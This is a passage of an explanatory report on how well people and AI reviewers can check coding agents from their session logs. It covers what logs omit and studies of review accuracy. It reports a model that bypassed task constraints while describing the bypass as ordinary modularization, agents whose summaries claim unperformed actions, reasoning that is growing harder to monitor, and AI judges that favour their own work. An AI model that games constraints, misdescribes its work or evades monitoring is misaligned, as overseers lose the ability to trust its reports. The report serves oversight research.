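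All these experiments used small models, but OpenAI found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On a set of "impossible" coding tasks, Astra often described its way around a constraint as ordinary modularization (splitting code into separate parts). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI does not regard Astra's descriptions as necessarily deliberate. Astra also wrote less reasoning than Sol and more often wrote almost none.

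Newer models may need to write down less of their reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty of competition math problems that a model could solve half the time without written reasoning, and expressed it as a length of time. Astra scored 30.9 minutes and Sol 3.6 minutes, although AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. A model that can do more without writing may also make more coding decisions that leave no reasoning for a log to store. Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is also harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models, though the text is still legible.

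An agent's logged reasoning is still worth reading. In OpenAI's tests, AI monitors that could read the agent's reasoning were substantially better at judging its behavior than monitors that saw only its actions. But GitHub's phrase "internal reasoning" is misleading if readers take it to mean the actual cause of an edit. It is safer to treat the reasoning as a lead to check, as the reviewing agent did in the cattrs session.

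### Options, files and questions that never came up

A session log doesn't include searches the agent never thought to run. When an agent missed the existing function in the Thoughtworks label task, its log could show the searches it made, but not the one that would have found the function.

Suppose a user asks an agent to retry failed card payments. The agent reads `payments.py`, adds three retries and runs the tests, which pass. It doesn't open `billing_rules.md`, where the team has noted that the payment provider treats a repeated request as a new charge unless it carries the original identifier. It also doesn't ask the user about duplicate charges. As a result, customers may be charged twice even though every entry in the log is accurate.

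A reviewer can find some of these omissions by listing the files related to the change and checking which of them the agent opened. Copilot's and Devin's logs allow this comparison, but Jules's API has no event for reading a file. Even a complete list of opened files can be misleading, because the agent may have seen part of another file in the output of a text search, or opened the right file and missed the important line.

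A reviewer can spot a question the agent never asked more easily than an option it rejected. Jules records its messages to the user as activities, so if a session has no such message before the work ended, Jules didn't ask a question. The reviewer still has to decide whether it should have. A Jules plan has fields only for the steps Jules chose, not for the options it rejected.

An operating-system record of opened files could confirm that no program opened `billing_rules.md`, but no record can list ideas that the model never generated. To bring out some of these ideas before a difficult task, users can ask Codex to interview them and challenge their assumptions, as OpenAI suggests. The questions and answers then become part of the session.

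### Effects inside a single command

A log entry for a command contains what the command printed, which may be very little of what it did. Suppose an agent runs `./reset_demo.sh` before testing a web page. The log shows the command, the line "Demo data ready" and exit code 0. The script may have done all of the following without printing anything more:

| What the script did | Record that could show it | Limit of that record |
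|---|---|---|
| Emptied a table in a database that colleagues share | The database's audit log | The entry may not identify the agent if it used a developer's account |
| Downloaded a program and ran it | A network log for the download, a process log for the run | A network log usually shows the address but not encrypted contents |
| Wrote a settings file that Git ignores | File-system snapshots from before and after | They miss files that the script created and deleted in between |
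| Left a background program running | A list of running processes | Someone has to save it before the sandbox shuts down |

If the script is in the repository, reading it is the easiest place to start. But it may call other programs, and the agent may have run a different version from the one in the final commit. Installing a library raises the same problem on a larger scale, since many package managers can run scripts that come with the library.

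Jules's record of a command combines normal output and error output in one block of text, so a reader cannot always tell them apart. Google defines no fields for network connections or processes.

Devin's list of edited files omits short-lived temporary files. Copilot may report resources it could not reach, but GitHub doesn't describe a similar list of successful connections. A reader may therefore learn about a blocked request but not about a successful one that changed an outside service.

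Codex runs offline by default, which reduces the problem more than any log would, because the agent normally cannot change an outside service. Teams that allow internet access could give the agent its own account on each service, so that the service's audit log would show the agent's actions separately from the developer's. They could then match the agent's entries to the session by time.

The service that runs the model can also do things that the session log doesn't record. Hou and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent hits a usage limit, falls back to a cheaper model, receives a faulty patch and gives up without a commit. A transcript might contain the failed work but list the model the agent originally requested. A gateway log could show the substitution if the request went through the gateway.

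### What the model could see at each step

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. In a short session, its input at step $i$ is roughly

$$X_i = (I, r, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $I$ contains the standing instructions, $r$ is the request and $s_1$ to $s_{i-1}$ are the earlier rounds. Long sessions may not fit. In Hou and colleagues' small deployment, sessions averaged 107 turns, and the longest had 526.

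On longer tasks, Codex may "compact" the context, which means that it summarizes the relevant information and discards less relevant details, according to OpenAI. If it does this after round $j$, the model's later input is roughly

$$X_i = (I, Z(r, s_1, \ldots, s_j), s_{j+1}, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

where $Z$ is the summary. Codex can compact repeatedly, so a later summary may itself draw on an earlier one. A log that still displays every round in full gives the impression that the model could see them all.

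Suppose an agent reads a comment at step 12 warning it not to round invoice amounts before adding tax. At step 60, Codex compacts the context into a summary that omits the warning, and at step 75 the agent rounds the amounts too early. A reviewer who finds step 12 in the log will probably conclude that the agent ignored the warning, when the warning was no longer in its input. A more emphatic comment might not help, but a rule in AGENTS.md should be more reliable because Codex loads that file automatically.

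Earlier reasoning can also disappear between a request and a follow-up. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not receive their reasoning from earlier turns, while GPT-5.6 models do if it is available. Reasoning also doesn't carry over when a user switches to a different family of models. For example, an agent might keep an apparently unused function because an outside plugin calls it, but not mention this in a visible message. If the user asks for a cleanup the next day, the model may delete the function because it no longer has that reasoning. Each OpenAI response includes the setting used for carrying over reasoning, so a product could store it in the log.

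Standing instructions are easier to reconstruct if they are in the repository. Codex can use a personal AGENTS.md file, one for the whole project and others in subfolders, and the file closest to the work takes priority. A reviewer should check the subfolder where the agent worked as well as the main folder, and look up the versions from the start of the session. A personal file may have no version history. If a product also supplies memories from earlier sessions, the reviewer needs their wording at the time, because someone may have edited or deleted them since.

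OpenAI documents compaction but does not mention a log entry that marks it or preserves the summary. Copilot's log shows how many tokens a session used, which can suggest that the context became crowded but not what the model lost. Jules's activity format has no field for the model's input, and Devin's description of its timeline does not mention one. A copy of every request to the model would provide the missing information. A team that runs its own agent could save these requests at a gateway, but with a background agent, normally only the vendor can save them.

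### Content that products cut or hide

Products shorten logs to save space and filter them to protect users. Visual Studio Code, for example, keeps a local store for searching past Copilot sessions. The store holds up to 1,000 characters of each user message and 5,000 of each response, according to Microsoft's *Query session history with chronicle*. If a 1,400-character request ends with "Do not change the public API", the stored copy may lack that sentence, and a reviewer who relies on it could approve a change that the user had forbidden. These limits apply to the search store, so the reviewer should open the full session if it still exists.

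Either the harness or the log viewer can shorten command output, and the difference affects what a reviewer can conclude. If the harness shortened it before passing it to the model, the log may accurately show what the model received, but a test failure in the missing part would have reached neither the model nor the reviewer. If the viewer shortened it afterwards, as with Devin's clipped command previews, the model may have received the failure and ignored it. A complete test report saved as a file outside the sandbox would show what happened in the test, but not what the model received.

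Filtering secrets is necessary but can remove useful evidence. Microsoft filters passwords, access keys and connection strings before it syncs data to the cloud. A connection string often combines a database's address with the login details. If an agent changes the structure of a database and the log shows only `DATABASE_URL=[removed]`, a reviewer can't tell whether it changed the test database or the one that customers use. Database audit logs would show which one it changed. A product could hide the password and leave the address visible.

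Vendors may also withhold the system prompt, the standing instructions they give the model. OpenAI published the instructions for codex-1, but Google's API for Jules has no field for them. If an agent copies a function instead of changing the shared original, a hidden instruction to keep diffs small might explain the choice, but the reviewer couldn't tell. Even logging just the prompt's version number would let reviewers see whether the instructions had changed between two sessions.

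### What watching live would add

Someone watching an agent live often reads the same log as someone reviewing its work later. GitHub, for example, directs users to one session log for both. If that log contains a summary of the agent's reasoning, the live watcher reads the summary too.

| Missing information | What a live watcher could gain |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | Usually nothing; can question the agent, but the answer is more text from the same model |
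| Unconsidered options | No extra record; can suggest a file or question before the agent finishes |
| Effects inside a command | Can inspect running programs and temporary files if the product gives access to the machine |
| The model's context | Little, unless the product shows when it compacts; can repeat an important instruction |
| Cut or hidden content | Output that the product displays live but does not store; no access to hidden instructions |

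Devin gives someone watching live the clearest advantage, because its Files and Terminal tabs connect to the running machine. The watcher could find the background program left by `reset_demo.sh`, or open a temporary file before the script deletes it. Without that access, the watcher sees the same command and line of output as everyone else.

The ability to intervene during a session has limits too. Copilot acts on a new message only after it finishes its current tool call, so a message sent while a script is running would arrive too late to redirect the script. A later reviewer may even know more about effects on outside services than someone who watched, because the reviewer can compare the session with the database's audit log, which the watcher probably didn't have open.

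## How people read agent logs and which errors they miss

Reviewers can miss an error even when the session log records it in full, because few people read a whole log. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) cites measurements of several coding agents, whose average run lengths ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens. At an ordinary pace, 23,000 tokens of plain English would take about an hour to read, and commands and error messages take longer.

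Much of that text may not help a reader check the result. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents and marked the steps a person would need to verify the answer. Runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were needed. The rest were mostly scrolling, dead ends and failed attempts. The useful share is probably higher in coding logs, where a failed attempt may be the most informative entry, as in the Thoughtworks session.

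### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on which errors people miss. It reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its interface groups the agent's actions under the steps of its plan and collapses each group once the step is complete (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Screenshots appear beside the text, and the agent finishes by giving an answer.

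In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, much as people do when they leave agents working in the background. They could edit the plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Wrong results | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a pizza to a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | Usually, the agent did not scroll down to the appetizer section |
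| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | Most often, the agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

The totals differ partly because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues left out runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time.

The wrong pizza order came from a participant who had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser, visible on the same screen, contained only two.

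These figures describe the person and the agent together, so they are not rates of missed errors. Some participants noticed a problem but failed to fix it. In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Another participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

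For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before, used these displays to judge answers that the agent had already produced. They could still open the original log.

- **Flowchart** showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** justified the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
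- **Specification** listed the requirements for a correct answer, each checked or unchecked, and then the agent's assumptions. For a Friday train ticket, one requirement would be that the search covered Friday. For a museum membership, an assumption might be that the family brings no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
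| **Flowchart** | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6 min 31 s |
| **Citation** | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6 min 30 s |
| **Specification** | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8 min 45 s |

Each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have done badly because its tasks were harder. The participants' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One called the steps "logical" and concluded that the answer was right. But an agent can visit the right pages in a sensible order and still misread one of them, and a flowchart looks much the same whether or not it did.

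The specification directs attention to the result, but its check marks depend on an accurate log. If the agent's log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the researchers also checked off that requirement in the display. A reader who trusted the check mark would have made the same mistake as the participant who trusted the log about the cart.

### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

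For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to highlighted text and screenshots that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web themselves and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

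The researchers reported the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between two averages as a multiple of the typical spread among individual results:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}}}{s}$$

Here, $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, $s$ is the standard deviation, and $J$ is a small-sample correction factor slightly below 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. People who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 271 seconds with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62, so $g$ is about −0.65 after the correction. For the accuracy results, the researchers used a version of the formula for repeated measurements of the same people.

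| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken when a person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7, when a person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The time saving is a medium-sized effect, but its interval includes zero, so the new interface may not save time. The estimate also covers only cases where people found the error.

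The accuracy result amounts to 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new interface, compared with 35 with the old one. The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the small gain came from rejecting no right answers with the new interface, down from two with the old one.

More worryingly, people who missed an error were over a point more confident with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the column of green check marks may have contributed. The estimate is rough, because the interval barely excludes zero and the calculation treats 22 judgments by 12 people as independent. Still, the result is a good reason not to choose a log viewer based on how confident reviewers feel using it.

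### What carries over to code

Web tasks like these come without a diff or a test suite. With committed code, a reviewer can easily catch a false claim like the one about the cart. If an agent reports that it changed three files, the reviewer can count them in the diff. A failing test can also reveal an error that nobody suspected.

Neither helps much with claims about anything outside the repository, such as a deployment. The agent's own tests may also be based on its mistaken assumptions. If an agent assumes that repeating a card payment is harmless, it probably won't write a test for duplicate charges. The habit of trusting a process that looks sensible probably carries over too, because a competent programmer would also search, read, edit and test.

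Hutter and Pradel tested how well 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates could find faults using coding-agent logs. Half read the raw logs in a code editor, and half used AgentStepper, a viewer that summarizes each event and shows how the code changed during the session. Each participant had 12 minutes per fault to find two faults, both in the software that ran the agent rather than in code the agent had written.

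In one fault, which closely resembled the cart error, a tool call returned a success message but the edit never reached the code. Only one of the six people with raw logs found this fault, compared with three of the five who used AgentStepper. Hutter and Pradel credit the intermediate diffs, which showed that the code hadn't changed despite the success message. The researchers excluded a sixth AgentStepper user because of prior experience with the agents. Across both faults, the raw-log group succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts and the AgentStepper group in 6 of 10.

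The groups were much closer on 14 questions about what another agent had done in a session, with median scores of 64% with raw logs and 67% with AgentStepper. Both comparisons are imprecise because so few people took part, but the results suggest that a reviewer can describe a session fairly well and still miss what went wrong in it.

### How developers check agents' work

Outside experiments, many developers don't try to read the log. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Most participants never deliberately read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at action logs only skimmed them. One developer looked at the plan and the result and did not care what the agent did in between.

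That developer was using the plan as a stand-in for the work, one of four shortcuts the researchers identified. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. A reviewer who relied on the plan would also miss the most common problem in the flowchart test, a reasonable plan that the agent carried out badly.

Developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One always asked the agent for test results because they were easier to review than the code. Another thought people could stop reading the code altogether if they could guarantee the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, and several participants acknowledged that the reliability of this shortcut depends on the quality of the tests.

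Spot checks were common too. One developer glanced over the names and inputs of new functions before pushing code and asked the agent about any that looked unnecessary. Another had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code in a large pull request, to check whether the main parts were present and connected properly. Such a check can reveal a missing component but is unlikely to reveal a rounding error inside one.

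Finally, some developers trusted the agent because they did not know the subject well enough to question it. One had released a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same request and trusted the result more if their answers matched. Matching answers are some evidence of correctness, but two models can make the same mistake.

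One participant took no shortcuts and read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Developers were generally stricter with established systems than with prototypes. After a follow-up request, some felt they had to review everything again, because an agent asked to fix one problem might change other parts of the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as a necessary response to more output than people can check, not as laziness. Interviews cannot show how many errors people miss by using them. The participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made it easier to do without the log. A quick look covers much less of a session that ran for hours.

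Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) found similar habits in *From Watching to Steering*, for which they interviewed 12 people who regularly used coding agents. Most reviewed the work after it was complete, although some followed the steps of ambiguous or risky tasks. Participants doubted agents' summaries because these often described actions without evidence that the agent had carried them out.

In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed the loss of attention directly, though in only four engineers. Each used Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor, to write a script that copied data between Excel workbooks. The engineers paid most attention during planning, when three read the plan closely. Once Cline began producing code and output, two looked away from the screen. Another made the remark that became the paper's title.

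Afterwards, none of the four engineers could say how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first function did. They could not look back at the code while answering, and few programmers would memorize the number of functions. The researchers had not planted any bugs, so the answers are evidence of shallow reading rather than missed bugs. It is more telling that the engineers mainly checked whether the Excel file looked right, and only the one who noticed a problem with it pressed the agent further.

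Developers can also get correct output from an agent without understanding it, or understand a solution that mostly fails. In *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026), ten experienced developers used GitHub Copilot on an unfamiliar program. One passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, while another passed few and explained it well. The groups of developers who most often asked the agent to check its work spent the least time testing it themselves. The sample is too small to generalize from, but replacing their own testing with the agent's checks would be a mistake if those checks were weak.

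### Too much detail or too little

A full log is too long for most people to read, and a summary can hide the step where the work went wrong. In the earlier invoice example, the summary "corrected the rounding function and ran the tests" would be accurate but hide the narrow test run and the later edit. Adding those details would help here, but whoever writes the summary has to know in advance which details matter.

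On average, participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison of displays ranked the original detailed log last for overall preference but first for helping them check an answer.

People may disagree about whether an agent really verified its work even after reading the whole log. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two people independently labelled 40 agent trajectories. Their judgments of whether the final answer was correct matched an automatic check every time, but they often disagreed about verification, with a kappa of 0.29.

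Some tools keep the log's detail and make it easier to navigate. Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which shows a session as a branching diagram with errors in red. They gave 20 people ten excerpts from coding sessions, each with a multiple-choice question about what had happened or what had gone wrong. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the ordinary log, and took an average of 44 seconds instead of 100.

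This result is much better than the linked checklist's, but the task was easier. Each participant had a short excerpt, a specific question and a list of possible answers, whereas a reviewer of a finished session has to decide whether anything is wrong at all. The two results are consistent if a good display helps people answer a question they already have but does less to make them suspect an error. Reviewers may therefore get more from a log if they first write down what they want to know, such as which tests ran after the last edit.

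In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers to rate a tool that draws an agent's reasoning, actions and results as a graph. The median rating was 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs, although one researcher rated the tool 1 out of 5 for being understandable without guesswork. These favorable ratings are weaker evidence because the survey did not measure whether anyone found more errors.

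### The Agent ATO timeline

*Agent ATO* (Kawamoto, Higo and Kula, 2026) describes a tool meant to make a whole session quick to scan without removing any steps. It takes the log of a coding agent called Pi and draws a row of small rectangles, each representing one model response and the tool calls it triggered. The rectangles run left to right in order, but their spacing doesn't represent time.

Below the full row, four more rows repeat the sequence, each highlighting one kind of activity: finding files in blue, reading them in green, changing them in red, and running tests, builds or scripts in yellow. Everything else stays grey, so the reader can still see what came before and after. A graph underneath shows how many tokens came from the model and how many from tool results. Pointing at a rectangle shows its command and highlights any repeats, and clicking it opens the details and output.

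The invoice session would appear as yellow, red, yellow, red. A reviewer could see at once that no test followed the last edit, which is one of the two gaps in the evidence. The other gap would be harder to spot because the full test run and the narrow one are both yellow. The colors show only the kind of activity, so a failing run also looks the same as a passing one. The reviewer still has to open the entry to learn what a test covered and whether it passed.

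The prototype works only with Pi, and Jules's API records too little detail to fill the blue and green rows.

Kawamoto and colleagues tried the timeline on two real bug reports, running Pi ten times on each. For a bug in how Immich, a photo-library program, ordered photos, they compared two attempts that took a similar approach. In one, the agent repeatedly tested its edits, which appeared on the timeline as yellow rectangles following red ones. In the other, the agent made several edits and ran no tests afterwards.

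The other bug was an unnecessary scrollbar in Metabase, a program for analyzing data. Two attempts to fix it used many tokens, one because the agent wrote at length while going back and forth between possible fixes, and the other because it read large files. In the first case, a user could tell the agent to choose a fix and continue. In the second, the user could have it read only the relevant part of a file.

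These cases show that the timeline can make differences between sessions visible, but the researchers picked the runs themselves and did not assess whether the repairs worked. They have not checked how accurately their rules assign the colors, and they ran no user study, so it is unknown whether reviewers would catch more errors with Agent ATO than with an ordinary log. A fair trial would give reviewers complete coding sessions, some with errors and some without, and count both the errors they miss and the correct work they reject.

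## AI reviewers that read the log

A language model can process in minutes a log that would take a person an hour to read. Cognition and GitHub offer AI tools that analyze a finished session or answer questions about it. Researchers have begun to measure whether an AI reviewer finds more faults in the code when it has the log as well as the diff.

### Session Insights, side chats and Copilot Chat

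Cognition calls its analysis tool Session Insights. When a session ends, Devin records the type of task, the programming languages and the tools it used. A session's size class depends on how much usage it consumed, and only the two largest classes, L and XL, get a full analysis automatically. For a smaller session, someone has to request the analysis, which takes about a minute.

The analysis lists detected issues, each with a description and a high, medium or low impact rating. A color-coded timeline beside the list shows key events, with those linked to an issue in bold. Another tab has a rewritten version of the user's original request, an explanation of each change, and a button that starts a new session with the new version. Users can also see which of the team's stored notes helped Devin and which misled it.

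Most of this is advice on getting better results from Devin next time. The documentation lists build failures, setup problems, wrong assumptions about the code and unclear scope as common issues. A wrong assumption would interest a code reviewer, but the list doesn't include false claims in the completion report. Session size is also a poor guide to which sessions need checking. The seven-minute invoice session would probably be too small for an automatic analysis, even though the agent deleted a function after its last test.

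A side chat can answer a specific question, but Devin cannot run commands there. It could find an assumption like the one about hooks in the cattrs session, but could not run a test to disprove it. The "Investigate with Devin" button opens a new, full session to analyze the old one in depth, so Devin should be able to run such a test there.

GitHub added two tools to Copilot Chat in June 2026 (*Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions*). One fetches the cloud agent's logs for a pull request, so the user can ask what changed, what the agent validated and why. The other finds and summarizes the user's own past sessions. GitHub suggests searching for sessions in which the agent struggled or the user had to correct it several times, which could help a team choose logs to read closely. GitHub does not specify whether a user can also fetch the log for a colleague's pull request. GitHub's *Gain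 insights across your agent sessions with /chronicle* describes a related command that turns a user's session history into progress summaries, tips and custom instructions for Copilot.

The documentation for these tools gives no figures on how often they find a real fault or miss one.

### A vendor's AI judging the vendor's agent

In both products, the vendor's AI judges the vendor's own agent. This could make the judgment too generous, and the way the vendor sets up the conversation seems to matter. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for real software issues and then rate how likely the patches were to be correct. The chance that a passing patch would score higher than a failing one was 0.99 when the patch appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the model had written the patch earlier in the same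 conversation, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. Telling the model that it had written the patch did not have this effect.

The models are older than those now in use, but the result supports starting a new session rather than asking in the original conversation. A side chat may fall between the two, since it receives the session's context. Devin's documentation does not specify how Devin presents that context to the model.

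A model that reviews a log in a fresh conversation can still prefer agents that run on its own family of models. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of sessions, each pairing an agent running on GPT-5.5 with one running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 18% of the 157 comparisons, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, and in 5% each preferred the agent from the other judge's family. Judgments of how pleasant the agent was to work with contributed most to the difference. On average, both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent, so the bias mainly affected close calls.

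Some of this preference may come from the style of the code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solutions to short Python exercises over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini and DeepSeek, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% and 64.2% of the time. When only one solution had a docstring, a short description of what the code does, Claude chose that solution 84% of the time. After the researchers normalized the code to remove such surface features, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own work.

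A reviewer model from another company is still a sensible precaution, but any model may favor well-documented code or accept an agent's unsupported claim, as the judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study often did.

### What the log adds to the diff

Luo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a log helps an AI reviewer find faults. They used 113 tasks across 91 repositories from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash each attempted every task, producing 339 implementations, each with its trajectory.

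The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol list the faults that a good reviewer should find in each agent's code. It compared the code with the task description and the DeepSWE task's reference solution, which neither the coding agents nor the reviewers saw. This produced 882 reference comments: 355 on GPT-5.5's code, 342 on Gemini's and 185 on GPT-5.6 Sol's.

For the reviews themselves, the researchers used the review modes of two terminal programs, Codex CLI and GitHub Copilot CLI, both running GPT-5.6 Sol. With code from three models and two review programs, there were six combinations. In each one, they measured recall, the share of reference comments that the reviewer also raised:

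$$R = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{113} C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{113} G_i}$$

Here, $G_i$ is the number of reference comments for task $i$, and $C_i$ is the number that matched something the reviewer wrote. Another run of GPT-5.6 Sol matched the comments, counting two as the same if the code change needed for one would also resolve, or mostly resolve, the other. When the reviewer in Codex CLI had only GPT-5.5's diff and the repository, it found 99 of the 355 faults, or 27.89%.

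Averaged over the six combinations, recall was 23.03% from the diff and 25.87% with the full trajectory, a gain of 2.83 points. Recall rose by as much as 6.76 points for GPT-5.5's code but fell slightly for GPT-5.6 Sol's code in both programs. Those drops amount to two comments in one program and one in the other, so they are better read as no improvement than as harm from the log.

The reviewers had access to the whole trajectory but read only about 10% of its text. Skipping most of a log can be reasonable, since much of it is file contents that the reviewer can open in the repository. But the reviewer has to choose what to read without first seeing which parts matter, as a person skimming does.

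In *TrajAudit*, Wang, Xie and Huo (2026) also found that a model makes poor use of a long log when it receives everything at once. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the logs of 102 failed coding sessions and asked it to find the first step at which the agent made the decisive error. With the complete log, it named the right step in 24.5% of cases. Their method hides tool output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error", and lets the model open any hidden part on request. It also begins with a guess about the cause, based on the failing test. With this method, accuracy rose to 52.0%. It fell to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without the hiding. The task was easier than ordinary review in one respect, because the model knew that every session had failed.

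### Four ways to present a trajectory

Luo and colleagues tried four alternatives to handing over the raw trajectory:

- **Messages** keeps the user's request and everything the agent wrote to the user, in order, and removes the tool calls and observations.
- **Self-selected signals** has the reviewer read the trajectory before the code and note whatever evidence it considers useful, in any format.
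- **Evidence-linked map** has the reviewer turn the trajectory into a list of facts and questions before it looks at the code. Each entry cites the events behind it. A priority question also names a place in the code, a case that might break it and a small test. The reviewer then investigates with up to ten such tests, and makes a separate pass through the code for problems the map missed.
- **Code-first adversarial scrutiny** reverses the order. The reviewer forms a view from the code, then uses the trajectory to challenge it.

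The costs and times in the table are the lowest and highest medians among the six combinations. Luo and colleagues reported the last three columns for every condition except the full trajectory.

| What the reviewer used | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments explaining a failure | Cost per review (US dollars) | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Diff only** | 23.03% | 22.90% | 0.36–0.56 | 1.85–2.42 |
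| **Full trajectory** | 25.87% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| **Messages** | 29.03% | 30.81% | 0.45–0.60 | 1.88–2.90 |
| **Self-selected signals** | 27.83% | 31.65% | 0.60–0.91 | 2.23–3.38 |
| **Evidence-linked map** | 30.35% | 40.40% | 1.13–2.06 | 3.22–7.12 |
| **Adversarial scrutiny** | 27.08% | 32.49% | 0.71–1.06 | 2.57–4.05 |

Comments count as explaining a failure if GPT-6 Astra linked them directly to a failure in DeepSWE's own tests. They matter most because they describe code that demonstrably did not do what the user asked. The map raised recall by 17.51 points on these comments and 6.94 points on the rest. But there were only 51 of them, an average of 17 for each coding model, so finding one more could raise recall in one combination by about 6 points.

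Messages did surprisingly well for its price. When the researchers repeated one combination three times, it tied with the map at 36.71%, compared with 27.14% for the diff alone. A team that can export only the agent's messages could probably get much of the benefit.

### From a remark in the log to a test

The cattrs session shows why an agent's messages can be useful to a reviewer. The agent remarked that the new mode could "delegate individual field conversion to the existing registered hooks", which led the reviewer to test the hooks.

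After registering the hook that always produced 999, the reviewer ran the same input through both conversion modes. The old mode returned 999, which showed that the hook worked and that the library was supposed to call it. The new mode returned 1 because it converted the field itself and never called the hook for the object containing it. Without the old mode's result, the 1 could also have meant that the reviewer had registered the hook incorrectly.

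A repaired failure can be just as useful a lead. Another task involved FastAPI, a Python library for building web services. Developers group web addresses into routers, which can be nested. The agent had to add a setting for automatic replies to OPTIONS requests, which programs send to find out what an address allows. Developers can turn the setting on or off, or leave it unset, in which case the surrounding router's setting should apply.

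While the agent was working on this, a test of which setting takes priority failed. The agent repaired the code, and all 11 tests in that group passed. The evidence-linked map recorded the failure and repair, along with the question of whether the repair also held when routers were nested or reused. The reviewer placed one router inside another and switched the setting on only at the outermost level. The service refused the request. The code had changed "unset" to "off" when it first copied the inner router's addresses, so the outer setting no longer had any effect.

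The earlier failure pointed to a part of the task that was difficult for the agent, and a related case was still broken after the repair.

### Other explanations for the gain

The diff-only reviewers did not receive the task description, while every reviewer with the trajectory could find the user's request in it. Some of the gain may come from knowing what the user wanted. This could especially affect comments that explain failures, because a reviewer who doesn't know the user asked for a feature is unlikely to notice that it is missing. In ordinary review, the reviewer usually has a pull-request description or a reported problem.

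Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that the request was not the whole explanation. Of the 4,928 questions in their maps, 98.74% cited events other than the request and 98.58% cited tool calls or observations. The full trajectory also contained the request but raised recall by only 2.83 points, which suggests that the request alone would not have raised it much more. Neither finding is conclusive, because a question can cite a tool call and still depend mainly on the request, and the bulk of the raw trajectory may have distracted reviewers enough to hide some of the request's benefit. The study did not test a reviewer that had the diff and the request but no log, which would have measured the request's effect directly.

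Extra work may also explain part of the map's advantage. The map review used 2.81 to 6.18 times as many input tokens as the diff-only review and included another pass through the code. The study had no diff-only reviewer with the same budget. Comparing Messages with diff-only reviews is fairer, because the Messages reviews took little longer and cost at most about a third more. Their mean recall was still six points higher.

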